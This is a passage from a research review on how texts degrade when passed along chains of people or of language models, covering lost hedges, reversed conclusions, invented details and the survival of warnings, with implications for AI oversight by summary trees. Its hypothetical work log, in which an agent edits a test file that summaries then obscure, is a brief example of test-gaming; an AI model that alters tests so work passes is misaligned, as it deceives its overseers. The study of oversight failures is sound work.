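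Passing a text from person to person damages it more than having one person recall it repeatedly. Roediger, Meade and colleagues (2014), in *Bartlett revisited*, compared the two methods directly, using lists of related words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired". People often recall a related word that wasn't on such a list, such as "sleep". When one person recalled a list several times, the number of correct words stayed about the same. In chains, correct recall fell, and there was more distortion relative to correct recall. A word list has no main point, so this result concerns only details.

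Gordon Allport and Leo Postman, in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), had participants pass a description of a picture along a chain by word of mouth. About 70 per cent of the details disappeared in the first five or six steps. As the account lost details, it became shorter and easier to grasp, which they called levelling. They also described sharpening, in which people keep a few details that then dominate the account, and assimilation, in which people change the account to fit their own expectations and interests.

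One of their pictures shows a white man holding a razor. Macmillan's *Spreading Rumors* describes how, after several retellings, people placed the razor in a Black man's hand, in line with a racial stereotype. A scorer who counted details would have recorded one small error, since the razor and both men were still in the account, but anyone who used the account to decide whom to arrest would have arrested the wrong man.

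### Main events and details

Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, measured how often a story's main event survived retelling. They wrote three stories of 13 to 16 sentences, each about someone with a problem, such as a student who doesn't know the answers in an exam. Each story had seven alternative endings that solved the problem in more or less surprising ways. Participants read a story for at least 20 or 40 seconds, depending on their place in the chain, then typed it from memory in their own words. The experiment produced 285 chains of three steps.

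After three steps the stories were 77 per cent shorter and contained 23.5 per cent of the original details. The event that solved the problem survived more often, in full in 50.3 per cent of the chains and in part in another 18.9 per cent, but almost a third of the chains lost it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with much shorter stories centred on the ending, nearly every chain kept it. A main point therefore seems fairly likely to survive three steps if there is little else to remember.

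A similar gap between gist and detail appeared when 80 psychology students passed on two stories in 16 chains of five. One was Bartlett's "The War of the Ghosts" and the other a familiar urban legend about a driver who gives a lift to a girl who turns out to have died two years earlier. Averaged over all versions, the students kept about 23 per cent of the details and 59 per cent of the broader themes. They remembered slightly more details from the legend than from Bartlett's tale (24 per cent against 21), but not significantly more themes. The two stories also deteriorated at similar rates, so the oddness of Bartlett's material explains only a small part of the losses. In both stories, most of the loss of detail came in the first two or three steps.

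Breithaupt and colleagues also had people rate how surprising each version was, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average fell by about 0.35 at the first retelling and then held steady, even as the stories kept getting shorter. In one story, a student finds a love letter from his teacher that contains the exam answers. In one chain, this became a story about a student who panics, steals the answer sheet and cheats his way to an A. Raters gave the original 6.1 for surprise and the new version 5.9. Breithaupt and colleagues suggest that retellers try to surprise their readers as much as the story surprised them, changing events if necessary.

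Surprise survived much less reliably when the event that caused it was lost. Where the event remained in full, the surprise ratings of the original and the third retelling correlated at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the story. Where the event had disappeared, the correlation was 0.15 to 0.46. Some of the original surprise may therefore outlast its cause, but a reader could not infer much from it about what had happened.

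Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke (2022), in *Serial reproduction of narratives preserves emotional appraisals*, tested whether other reactions to a story survive retelling, using 12,840 participants. As the stories became shorter and less coherent, ratings of how happy, sad or embarrassing they seemed held steady, but ratings of disgust and risk did not. The risk result matters more for oversight, because many key claims are warnings.

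### Conclusions in medical abstracts

In the experiments described so far, people worked from memory, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was forgetting. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, let participants see the text while they summarised it. Their experiment is the closest human counterpart to a chain of model-written summaries.

The experiment used 16 abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on vaccination, breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and nutrition. Each abstract was about 2,000 characters long and went through eight chains of five people. The first person in a chain cut it to 1,000 characters, and the next four each shortened the previous person's summary, to 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. For comparison, other participants wrote summaries of the same five lengths directly from the abstracts. Both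 groups had to leave out material to meet the limits, so a difference between them at the same length shows the effect of working from someone else's summary.

The researchers divided each abstract into facts about the people studied, the treatment or habit under investigation, the outcomes and the conclusion. Three annotators judged whether each summary captured each fact fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it. The largest loss was in the conclusion, which the chains represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length did. The table shows what share of all fully captured facts concerned the people studied and what share concerned the conclusion.

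| Summary length (characters) | People studied, chains | People studied, direct | Conclusion, chains | Conclusion, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 38% | 35% | 10% | 14% |
| 250 | 36% | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| 125 | 32% | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| 64 | 29% | 14% | 4% | 13% |

A 64-character summary has room for one short statement. People at the end of a chain were more likely than people who had the abstract to use that space to say who took part in the study, and less likely to say what the study found. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call this a "tunnel vision" effect, in which less important information becomes more prominent. This may happen because someone who sees only a short summary has little information about the study's purpose.

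One of the abstracts reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking and other differences. The qualification became harder to follow as one chain shortened the text, and the last summary contradicted the study's conclusion. The final reader would have had no reason to suspect the error, because a short claim that coffee is dangerous looks as complete as a claim that it isn't.

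The experiment also provides evidence on whether losses level off. Key terms such as "mortality" became more likely to survive with each further step, which is consistent with a stable core of terms. Facts became less likely to survive, so counting the surviving terms would have overstated how much was preserved. However, each step also halved the available space, which may explain much of the growing loss of facts. Direct summaries also became less likely to keep a fact as they got shorter.

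The summaries were hard to grade, and the three annotators disagreed in a third of cases. For example, if a study had 1,067 participants and a summary gives the number as a thousand, one annotator might call the fact partly preserved and another might call it wrong. The researchers reviewed the grades by hand.

### Social, negative and stereotyped content

In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (2006), Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar sent several kinds of text along chains of people. People reproduced gossip about relationships more fully and more accurately than comparable material about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. A second experiment found the same advantage after controlling for how well each text held together as a narrative, which counts against Breithaupt and colleagues' suggestion that people may simply have favoured material that was more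 like a story. If the result applies to work logs, a chain of summaries would preserve a finding about a quarrel between programmers better than one about a program's tests.

Negative content also survives well. Bebbington and colleagues, in *The sky is falling* (2017), found that chains kept negative events better than positive ones and tended to turn ambiguous events into negative ones. Acerbi tested the effect by changing one detail in stories of five or six sentences. In a story about an outbreak of disease at a hospital, for example, the disgusting version gave contact with contaminated faeces as the likely source. Each altered version went through 60 three-person chains, as did its neutral counterpart. Negative and threatening details survived better than neutral ones, but disgusting details did not.

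These results give some reason to expect that warnings will outlast reassurances, but the effect depends on people recognising the warnings as warnings.

An unexpected detail may survive well in early retellings and poorly in later ones. The psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima wrote a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. As *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* recounts, people reproduced the contradictory details in the first two steps, but the details that fitted the stereotypes survived better towards the end of the chains. Stopping the experiment after two steps would have led to the wrong conclusion about longer chains.

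Stubbersfield (2022) reviews evidence that a storyteller's prestige influenced the retelling of stories less than social, threatening or negative content did. Attributing a warning to an important person may therefore do little to preserve it.

### Warnings and readers' opinions

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) measured people's opinions as well as the messages they passed on. The study ran 15 chains, most with nine or more people, and analysed up to the first ten people in each. The first participant spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about the benefits and dangers of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan with the second participant, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The discussions had no time limit.

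In a typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all three in distorted form. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across all the chains, the chance of losing a piece of information was highest at the first two positions and then settled at about 20 per cent per step. At that rate, a piece that had survived the early steps would have about a one in five chance of surviving seven more. There was no sign that any core of information became safe from further loss.

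The overall impression lasted better. Moussaïd and colleagues counted the sentences that presented triclosan as dangerous and those that presented it as safe. Both kinds became rarer, but the reassuring sentences disappeared faster, so the alarming ones made up a growing share of the remaining judgements. The chains also ended up on different topics, such as Greenpeace protests in one and breastfeeding in another. On average, 53 per cent of the information in one chain's first message was missing from another chain's first message, and by the tenth message the figure was 87 per cent.

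People's opinions tended to move from their earlier views towards the message, whether it was more alarming or more reassuring. After the discussion, participants marked on a line how dangerous they thought triclosan was. Almost none had heard of it before, so the researchers estimated their earlier views from a question about chemicals in food and cosmetics. For every extra point of difference between the message and the earlier view, opinion shifted by about another 0.45 of a point.

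People who ended up more worried also tended to drop reassuring statements and emphasise alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25). In simulations based on the experiment, like-minded people eventually changed even a balanced message to match their own view, much as learners in Griffiths and Kalish's theory converge on their prior. Someone at the end of such a chain could have a definite opinion about triclosan but very little of the evidence needed to defend or revise it.

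Access to the original may not correct this bias toward negative statements. Later experiments used the same kind of chain with topics that people dread to different degrees, including nuclear power and food additives. Negative statements again became more common, especially on the more dreaded topics. Showing some participants the original information again did not reduce the bias. Participants who knew more about the subject were less affected.

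### Instructions, expertise and wording

Most participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by making mistakes. Moussaïd and colleagues paid everyone a flat 15 euros. *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* (2025) reused the stories by Breithaupt and colleagues and also deliberately offered no reward for accuracy. Someone whose job depended on an accurate summary might well do better.

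Instructions to be accurate help a little. In the student chains with the urban legend and "The War of the Ghosts", half the chains had to reproduce the story as exactly as possible, as if giving a statement to a police officer, while the others told it as if to a friend. The strict instructions raised the share of details kept from 20 to 25 per cent and the share of themes from 55 to 64 per cent. But the advantage in details had disappeared by the fourth step, and the instructions helped only with the familiar legend. Even participants who try hard to be accurate can reproduce only what the previous participant wrote down. The students also only imagined the police officer, so this is a weak test of what people would do if mistakes had real consequences.

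Expertise seems to help most when the expert reads the original. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues quizzed their participants on each medical topic. Among people who summarised the abstracts directly, the top quarter in the quiz lost significantly fewer facts than the bottom quarter. In the chains, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many facts they preserved. The researchers suspect that knowing the subject helps someone understand a difficult abstract, but is of little use once a less knowledgeable person has introduced errors. If so, a chain with only one expert should start with that expert.

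A good early summary can be a better starting point than the original. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked separately at summaries written from the best version in the previous step. These preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as direct summaries did, perhaps because a clear short text is easier to condense than an abstract full of jargon. The conclusion was one of the exceptions, surviving less well than in direct summaries.

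Keeping the original wording also helped preserve facts. The researchers compared pairs of summaries that were about equally accurate but differed in how many of the original's key terms they contained. Which summary the next participant received made little difference in the early steps, but in later steps the summaries with more of the original terms lost fewer facts. This fits Bartlett's chains, in which small changes of wording accumulated until the story had a different meaning. However, the number of surviving terms is only a rough measure of how closely someone followed the original text.

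### Rumours outside the laboratory

Rumours may survive better outside the laboratory. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour in a girls' school and followed its spread. They found no sign of distortion, though serial reproduction experiments had led them to expect it. New rumours also appeared, and pupils passed on the rumour and speculated much more when the issue was important to them.

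Allport and Postman had already conceded that their experiments were artificial. In ordinary life a listener can question the speaker, although they thought listeners seldom did. The triclosan chains suggest that conversation alone does not prevent loss, because those participants could talk for as long as they liked and still lost most of the information. A planted rumour is also easier to pass on accurately because it is usually a single short claim, and people can hear it from several others, so one person's mistake need not affect everyone.

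Serial reproduction experiments mainly test what people remember, but outside the laboratory people can also choose what to pass on. In a second experiment, Acerbi asked people whether they would share his stories on social media. They were more willing to share the negative story than its neutral counterpart, but no more willing to share the threatening story than its counterpart, even though threatening details had survived well in the chains.

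These are serious objections to using the chains to model rumour. They matter less for repeated summarising, where each summariser usually has a single input, must produce an output and cannot question whoever wrote the input. In these respects, a laboratory chain resembles an oversight scheme more than a school rumour does.

### From conclusions to decisions

A conclusion can disappear or reverse while less important facts survive, even when everyone in the chain is trying to convey what matters most. The risk seems lower for a short story about one event than for a technical text with a qualified conclusion. The work log is more like the technical text. Its key claim is also harder to recognise than the conclusion of a medical abstract, which usually comes at the end and often has its own heading.

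None of these researchers tested whether people would make the same decision from the last version as from the original. The opinions about triclosan come closest to such a test, but there was no correct answer to judge them against. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not grade hedges separately, so a summary that dropped "probably" might still have received full marks. Each participant received only one text, so the experiments do not show how well people would preserve a single warning while merging a dozen summaries into one.

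## What chains of language models keep and lose

Chains of language models lose most of a text's details, even though each model has access to the text it is retelling. Much of the loss happens early in the chain. The models also change the meaning of some details they keep. How much they lose or change depends on the instruction, the model and the amount of randomness in its word choice.

### A news article after 100 steps

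*Lost Before Translation* reports the most detailed experiment. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote a 195-word news article about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate three libraries. The article gives the council's vote (6-3), quotes the library director and a councillor who voted against the plan, and includes survey results and a construction schedule. They marked 26 elements of the article, such as names, figures and hedges, and sent it through 100 separate chains of 100 steps each. Every step used a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

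After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 elements remained, or 34 per cent. About two-thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the number then stayed close to nine. The text shrank to about 50 words. The final versions still scored about 0.78 against the original on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is a complete match. A score like that mostly shows that a text is still about the same subject.

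The kinds of information differed greatly in how long they lasted, as their half-lives show.

| Kind of information | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Place, organisation, sum of money, quantities | More than 100 steps |
| People's names, dates, the council's vote | 7 to 57 steps |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | 1 to 3 steps |
| Claims and hedges | 1 step |

The name of the city survived in every chain. The "claims" in the table are opinions that the article attributes to someone, such as the councillor's view that the timeline was unrealistic. A reader at the end of a chain could therefore always learn where the libraries were, but rarely who had objected or why.

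These half-lives come from a single article that contains only one place name, one organisation and two hedges. One of the hedges, "acknowledged concerns", reports what the mayor conceded and does little to mark a claim as uncertain. The 100 chains show precisely how Gemini treats this article, but they are weak evidence of how quickly models drop hedges in general.

### Details that survive with a new meaning

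Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chains delete information without replacing it, because the texts became shorter but stayed on topic, but their published examples suggest that this is only partly right. In the original article, the councillor warns of cost overruns and mentions a 2019 parks project that went 40 per cent over budget. In one final version, the library project itself faces "potential budget overruns of up to 40%", so the figure now describes a different project and one councillor's objection is presented as fact. The same version says the project starts in January 2024, although the article gives only the month.

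A chain that started from a social media post invented much more. In the post, the writer is moving to Seattle for a job at a technology company and will leave the old job on 15 March. In the final version, 15 March is the start date of the new job. That version also has the writer looking for housing in one of three named areas and insisting on living near the light rail line, although the original post doesn't mention housing.

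Translation can do the same. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story, translated into Thai and back, began by reporting that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it and caused an explosion. The number 50,000 lasted throughout, but it changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

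Anyone who measures survival by looking for names and numbers would count these details as preserved. In the invented work log, a final page could keep both "test file" and "entry 412" but report that the agent had repaired the test file in that entry. The overseer would then see no reason to look up the entry, even though the reference is correct.

Mohamed and colleagues used a measure that catches such changes. It breaks each new version into small statements, and a second model checks each statement against the original. This measure misses omissions, which can be found by counting the surviving elements. But counting misses the changes that the first measure catches, so a study of key claims would need to use both methods.

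### How certain the text sounds

Hedges disappeared quickly from the library article, and its claims had the same half-life. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude from the loss of hedges that chains make claims sound more certain. They say that assertions often outlasted the hedges attached to them, but they don't report how often this happened. If a hedge vanishes together with its claim, no overstated claim is left. To measure how much chains overstate claims, a researcher would have to count how many of the surviving claims had lost their hedges.

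Another of their experiments gave a different result. They wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely tentative to absurdly confident, and ran 100 chains from each. On a scale from 0 (fully hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, all ten versions averaged close to 4.4. The four most hedged versions rose by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and the five most assertive fell by 1.3 to 2.6.

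The two results are compatible, because a pull towards the middle would still make a councillor's tentative remark firmer. But a score for a whole text may not show how its individual claims changed. One of the confident versions called it "an irrefutable fact" that sweeteners lead to weight loss. In the final text that Ghafouri and Ferrara published, people use sweeteners "to help" reduce calories and manage their weight. The new wording sounds more moderate, but it also drops the claim that sweeteners work and gives only the reason people use them.

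One of the hedged versions mentioned "scattered observations" and the possibility that people's preferences might shift elsewhere. The final text in its chain cites "recent research" and explains that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day. It still concludes that the effect on weight is uncertain, but it now includes a source and a mechanism that the original did not contain, and a reader of the final text could not tell that they were added.

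A single summary can make a conclusion too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that extended a result from the people studied to a whole category of people, changed it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. In one trial, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. This left out the 26-week limit and added a general claim about safety that the original conclusion did not make.

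Across all the models, the odds that a text contained such a broad conclusion were about twice as high for summaries as for the original abstracts. For medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for experts' summaries of the same articles. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect.

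Many of these changes are mild, however. For example, rewriting "was associated with" as "is associated with" counts as an overgeneralisation, but few decisions would depend on it. Peters and Chin-Yee broke the changes down by type for the four older models they tested, which turned a description into a recommendation in at most 5 per cent of their summaries. The study is therefore good evidence that models overgeneralise conclusions, but it does not estimate how often this would mislead someone who had to act on a conclusion.

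The text that a model summarises may already have lost some of its caution. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. *SciZoom* (2026) found that the frequency of hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. The use of models to help write abstracts is a plausible cause, though fashions in academic writing could also have changed. In either case, an abstract is already a summary, so a model that summarises it adds a second step to the chain.

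### Arguments that share a text

An overseer's summary usually has to combine material that supports different conclusions. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with a balanced text that set out three views on how organisations should manage personal data. One stressed the benefits of wide access, another the risk of misuse and a third the effect on public trust. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. All the originals acknowledged that every option involved trade-offs, but only 59 per cent of the final texts did.

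The 0.91 figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers counted a view as present only if the text contained at least two keywords from a list. A view that survived in other words would count as lost. One of their final texts is a numbered list of trade-offs that touches on access, risk and trust, but it no longer contains anyone's reasons for preferring one side. An overseer would need those reasons to decide between the sides.

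They also tested two texts, each with four competing arguments, two strong and two weak. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and the other about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Drawing on earlier research into public opinion, they called an argument strong if it used considerations that people tend to think of unprompted and find persuasive. They checked their choices with ratings from another language model. They then searched the final texts for eight key phrases from each argument.

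On average, 25 per cent of the phrases from strong arguments survived, compared with 14 per cent from weak ones. Whether an argument supported or opposed the proposal made almost no difference (19 per cent compared with 20). When each argument went through its own chains, strong arguments had a small advantage for housing and none for the speaker. For example, the argument that denser housing would reduce emissions kept 34 per cent of its phrases alone but 14 per cent alongside the others. The free speech argument kept more alongside the others (27 per cent) than alone (18 per cent).

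Overall, weak arguments lost 15 percentage points from competition in a shared text, and strong ones lost only 3. This difference comes from just eight arguments and was not statistically significant (p = .13). There is much better evidence that strong arguments outlast weak ones within a shared text than that sharing a text harms weak arguments more in general. The shared texts were also several times longer than the single arguments, so the model had more to cut, and some of the loss could come from that rather than from competition.

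Strong feelings also faded in a combined text. Ghafouri and Ferrara combined five posts about changing jobs, which ranged in tone from flat to overwhelmed. On a scale from 1 to 7, the most intense passage in the combined text fell from 6.85 to 2.51 over 100 steps, while the calmest fell only from 2.31 to 1.22. If models treat warnings in the same way, one alarmed report among several calm ones would sound much like the rest. That would be a problem at every merge in a summary tree. However, these posts expressed excitement about new jobs, and nobody has run the same test on reports of faults or misconduct.

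### Instructions, models and randomness

The instruction to share "the important parts" encourages a model to shorten a text but doesn't define "important." In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared three other instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They used six models and 20 starting texts, and ran five chains of 50 steps for each combination. At every step, they measured the text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity.

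They also devised a way to measure how strongly a chain pulls texts towards an attractor. They plotted each property at the end of the chains against its value at the start, then fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. It is 1 when every text ends at the same value wherever it began, and 0 when the differences between the texts persist in full. The attractor's position is I/(1 − s), the value at which a text would not change. In an invented example where I is 4 and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 5. A text that starts at 10 ends the first chain at 6, and would end a second chain of the same length at 5.2.

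Perez and colleagues found that the pull was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. The more freedom the instruction gave, the less the final text depended on the original. For comparison, the sweetener texts kept only about 8 per cent of the initial gap between the hedged and the assertive versions, which would correspond to a pull of roughly 0.9.

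On average, texts became shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B but longer in chains of GPT-4o mini and Mixtral. The drop from 195 to 50 words in the library experiment may therefore be due in large part to its instruction. Perez and colleagues did not check facts, so a text could have kept its length and tone through 50 steps and still ended up with the wrong driver paying the fine.

Strict instructions also helped in the translation experiments, which did include facts. Mohamed and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three different prompts for the same 30 news texts. The simplest was just a request for a translation, while the strictest prohibited adding, omitting or modifying any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the original meaning. When they asked models to rephrase texts while keeping the full meaning, however, accuracy kept falling, with no clear sign of levelling off after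 100 steps. Chains that mixed three models did worse than chains of any one of them. All three were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so larger models might do better.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also affected accuracy. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds of translation and then held steady, as would be expected if the chain settled into repeating the same wording. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and never stabilised. Ghafouri and Ferrara used a temperature of 1 throughout, so some of the losses they measured may be avoidable. Lower temperature also helped in science summaries, where Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

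It is less clear whether asking for accuracy helps. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) repeated an earlier telephone-game experiment in which GPT-3.5 was told to pass on messages "as accurately as possible" along chains of 15 steps. Across 100 chains with that phrase and 100 without it, the messages drifted from the originals significantly faster when the phrase was left out. The paper is about whether models can stand in for people in social research, so it treats the phrase as a flaw that hides how models would naturally behave. Someone designing an oversight system could add the phrase as an easy precaution.

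But one result raises doubts about the measurement. Another 100 chains, instructed to be as inaccurate as possible, did not drift significantly faster than the chains given no instruction about accuracy. Perhaps GPT-3.5 is inaccurate unless asked to be accurate. Or the measure, which compares the overall meaning of two messages, may barely change when a number is wrong or a "not" is missing.

When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies into the science summaries, the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with its rate of overgeneralisation falling from 11 to 4 per cent. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind.

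These findings may differ because the tasks differ. Unlike a translator, a summariser can't obey an instruction to leave nothing out. A general request for accuracy doesn't help it choose what to cut, and a broad, simple conclusion may look like an accurate way to save space. It would be more useful to test instructions that name what to keep, such as hedges, sources and objections, but none of these chains did.

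### The first few steps

Results after 100 steps provide little direct evidence about a summary tree with three or four rounds, so the half-lives are more informative. Hedges and attributed claims in the library article had a half-life of one step, meaning that at least half of them were gone after a single retelling. If the next two retellings each removed the same share, at most one in eight would be left after three. Stopping early would save some of the names and dates, but most of the hedges would already be gone.

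The sweetener experiment can't show how quickly certainty shifts at the start. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored the texts only at every tenth step, so all the steps that matter for a tree fall between their first two measurements.

Oversight also compresses text far more at each step. The library article shrank to about a quarter of its length over 100 steps, whereas a single merge of 12 summaries can shrink its material to a twelfth. A tree with four rounds could therefore lose more than a chain with far more steps, although these experiments give no way to estimate how much.

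The later steps matter for a running summary, and the evidence on them is mixed. The loss of facts from the library article levelled off, but the model kept adding the language of frameworks and instructions to the text about personal data throughout the 100 steps. Levelling off can also mean that almost nothing is left to lose. In the most complicated chains that Mohamed and colleagues ran, each round translated a text through four other languages and back into English. Only about 5 per cent of the text's statements still agreed with the original after ten rounds, and about 4 per cent after 100.

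Testing a single step is not enough to choose a model for such a system. Perez and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral 7B wrote less toxic text than Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. Likewise, a model that keeps more hedges than another in its first summary could keep fewer in later ones, and only a test of the full chain would reveal this.

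### What readers make of the final text

Ghafouri and Ferrara also tested how these changes affect readers. They recruited about 200 people for each topic. Each person read either the original or a version that had gone through 100 steps and then a final rewrite for a human reader.

People who read the original library article answered 81 per cent of four factual questions correctly, while those who read the final version answered 42 per cent correctly. Of those who read the final version, 78 per cent knew how much the city would spend and 88 per cent knew how many residents supported the plan, but only 2 per cent knew how many jobs it would create and 1 per cent knew who had called the timeline unrealistic. These last two scores were low because the final version mentioned neither the jobs nor the councillor, not because readers had forgotten them. All of these readers saw the same chain's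 final version, which happened to keep the figure for public support. Most percentages disappeared from the chains, so readers of a different chain's text might have done worse.

Readers also found some of the final texts more believable. On a scale from 1 to 7, the credibility of the hedged sweetener text rose from 3.8 to 4.4 and that of the assertive one from 3.4 to 4.3. They also thought the final texts expressed a more appropriate level of confidence.

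The recall scores come from the library article and the credibility ratings from the sweetener texts, so no single text showed that chains leave readers both knowing less and trusting more. People who read the shortened library article felt less well informed than those who read the original (2.9 against 3.5 out of 7). The sweetener originals were also unusually easy to improve on, since one had hedges in almost every phrase and the other presented its results as beyond question, so the experiment doesn't show that a chain would make an ordinary, sensibly worded report more credible.

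The final rewriting for a human reader hardly changed the facts in the library text, but it greatly changed the emotions in some of the other texts. Posts by an anxious author still read as anxious in 96 per cent of chains after 100 steps. After one rewriting for a human reader, only 27 per cent did, and more than half read as hopeful. Angry posts fell from 94 to 59 per cent. This is worrying for oversight, because the last summary in a tree is often the one that a model writes for a person. A work log contains less emotion than a personal post, and a prompt that asked about risks might avoid the problem, but the last step is worth testing separately.

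The readers' opinions changed much less than their knowledge. Support for the library project did not differ significantly between the two groups. Average support for hosting the university speaker was 4.8 out of 7 among people who read the original arguments and 4.7 among those who read the final text. But those who read the final text felt less sure of their position and thought the text much less fair to both sides.

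This should give an overseer little comfort, because neither text contained a statement that settled the question. Few people would oppose a library because they hadn't heard how many jobs it would create. In the work log, by contrast, the sentence about the test file may be the only reason to reject the repair. To test whether a chain changes decisions of that kind, researchers would have to start with texts in which one claim determines the right answer, then compare the verdicts of people who read the original with those of people who read the last summary.

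## Whether findings about people carry over to models

People and language models tend to favour the same kinds of content when they retell a text, but they differ in when they lose details, how much they invent and how they respond to instructions. Experiments on people are therefore a reasonable guide to which kinds of claim a chain of models might lose, but not to how many will survive.

### The texts of five human experiments

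In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tested whether a model shares people's preferences. They gave ChatGPT-3 the texts used in five earlier experiments on people, including those by Kashima, Bebbington and Mesoudi. They asked the model to summarise each story and make it shorter, and said it could omit some information. They then fed the summary back with the same request, for three steps in all, and ran five chains for each experiment. They had preregistered the prediction that the model would favour the same content as people.

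ChatGPT showed the same biases as people in all five experiments, though the size of the effect varied. The largest was for threats. Across several consumer reports, including one on a running shoe, the share of details retained was about 52 percentage points higher for threats, such as a strap that could sprain an ankle, than for other statements. The advantage was 32 points for social over non-social information, 12 points for negative over positive events, and only 6 points for details that fitted gender stereotypes. Some events were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. Like people, ChatGPT tended to resolve these negatively.

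The details of the results differed more. Mesoudi's participants had reproduced gossip and ordinary social information equally well, whereas ChatGPT reproduced gossip clearly better. Kashima's participants had at first kept more of the details that contradicted stereotypes, but ChatGPT kept more of the stereotypical ones from the first step. ChatGPT made most of its changes at that step, and the story then stayed broadly the same. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's biases to the human writing in its training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

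This is good evidence about the direction of the biases, because the result was the same for five different sets of material, but weak evidence about their size. ChatGPT's outputs varied so little that five chains are not much more informative than one, and the people in the original experiments had followed different instructions. The model also dates from January 2023. The result about threats is the most encouraging for an overseer, but the danger is explicit in a sentence about sprained ankles and not in one like "Updated the test file".

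### The same instructions for people and ChatGPT

Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, came closer to a matched comparison. They started from 116 stories of roughly 120 to 160 words, which 348 people had already retold in chains of three. They then gave ChatGPT-3 the same stories and instructions, using different accounts so that no retelling could draw on an earlier version.

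ChatGPT cut each story sharply at the first retelling and changed it little afterwards, while people shortened the stories gradually and kept changing them. At every step, 55 to 60 per cent of the concepts in a person's version were not in the version that person had read. Some of the new material was plainly invented, but a new concept can also be an accurate description of the same event from another angle.

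In one of the stories, a lonely older man likes to talk politics with his neighbours, who make the excuse that they have work to do. In ChatGPT's first retelling, the neighbours "politely decline due to work", and the next two versions kept this. In the human chain, the neighbours soon dropped out of the story. By the second retelling, the man and his wife were arguing about politics so much that she preferred to be with their grandson.

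The human error is larger and easier to spot for anyone who has the original. ChatGPT made a subtler error when it turned an excuse into a fact in the first retelling. Someone who compared the second and third retellings with their inputs would have found nothing wrong. If models generally behave this way, the first summary of a passage deserves more checking than later ones, at least in a chain where nothing forces further cuts.

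People also used "not" and similar words about twice as often as ChatGPT did (1.01 per cent of words against 0.47). This could matter for a finding such as "the agent did not run the original tests", but it does not show that ChatGPT lost negative statements, because "declined" can replace "did not accept". People were more likely to keep words that children learn early, while ChatGPT showed no such preference, so technical terms may survive better in chains of models than in chains of people.

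The match was incomplete in one important way, because only the people had to write from memory. They read the story on one page and wrote their version on the next, without being able to look back. ChatGPT was also told to remember the story, but it had the story in its context window while it wrote.

### Five summaries of 50 to 60 words

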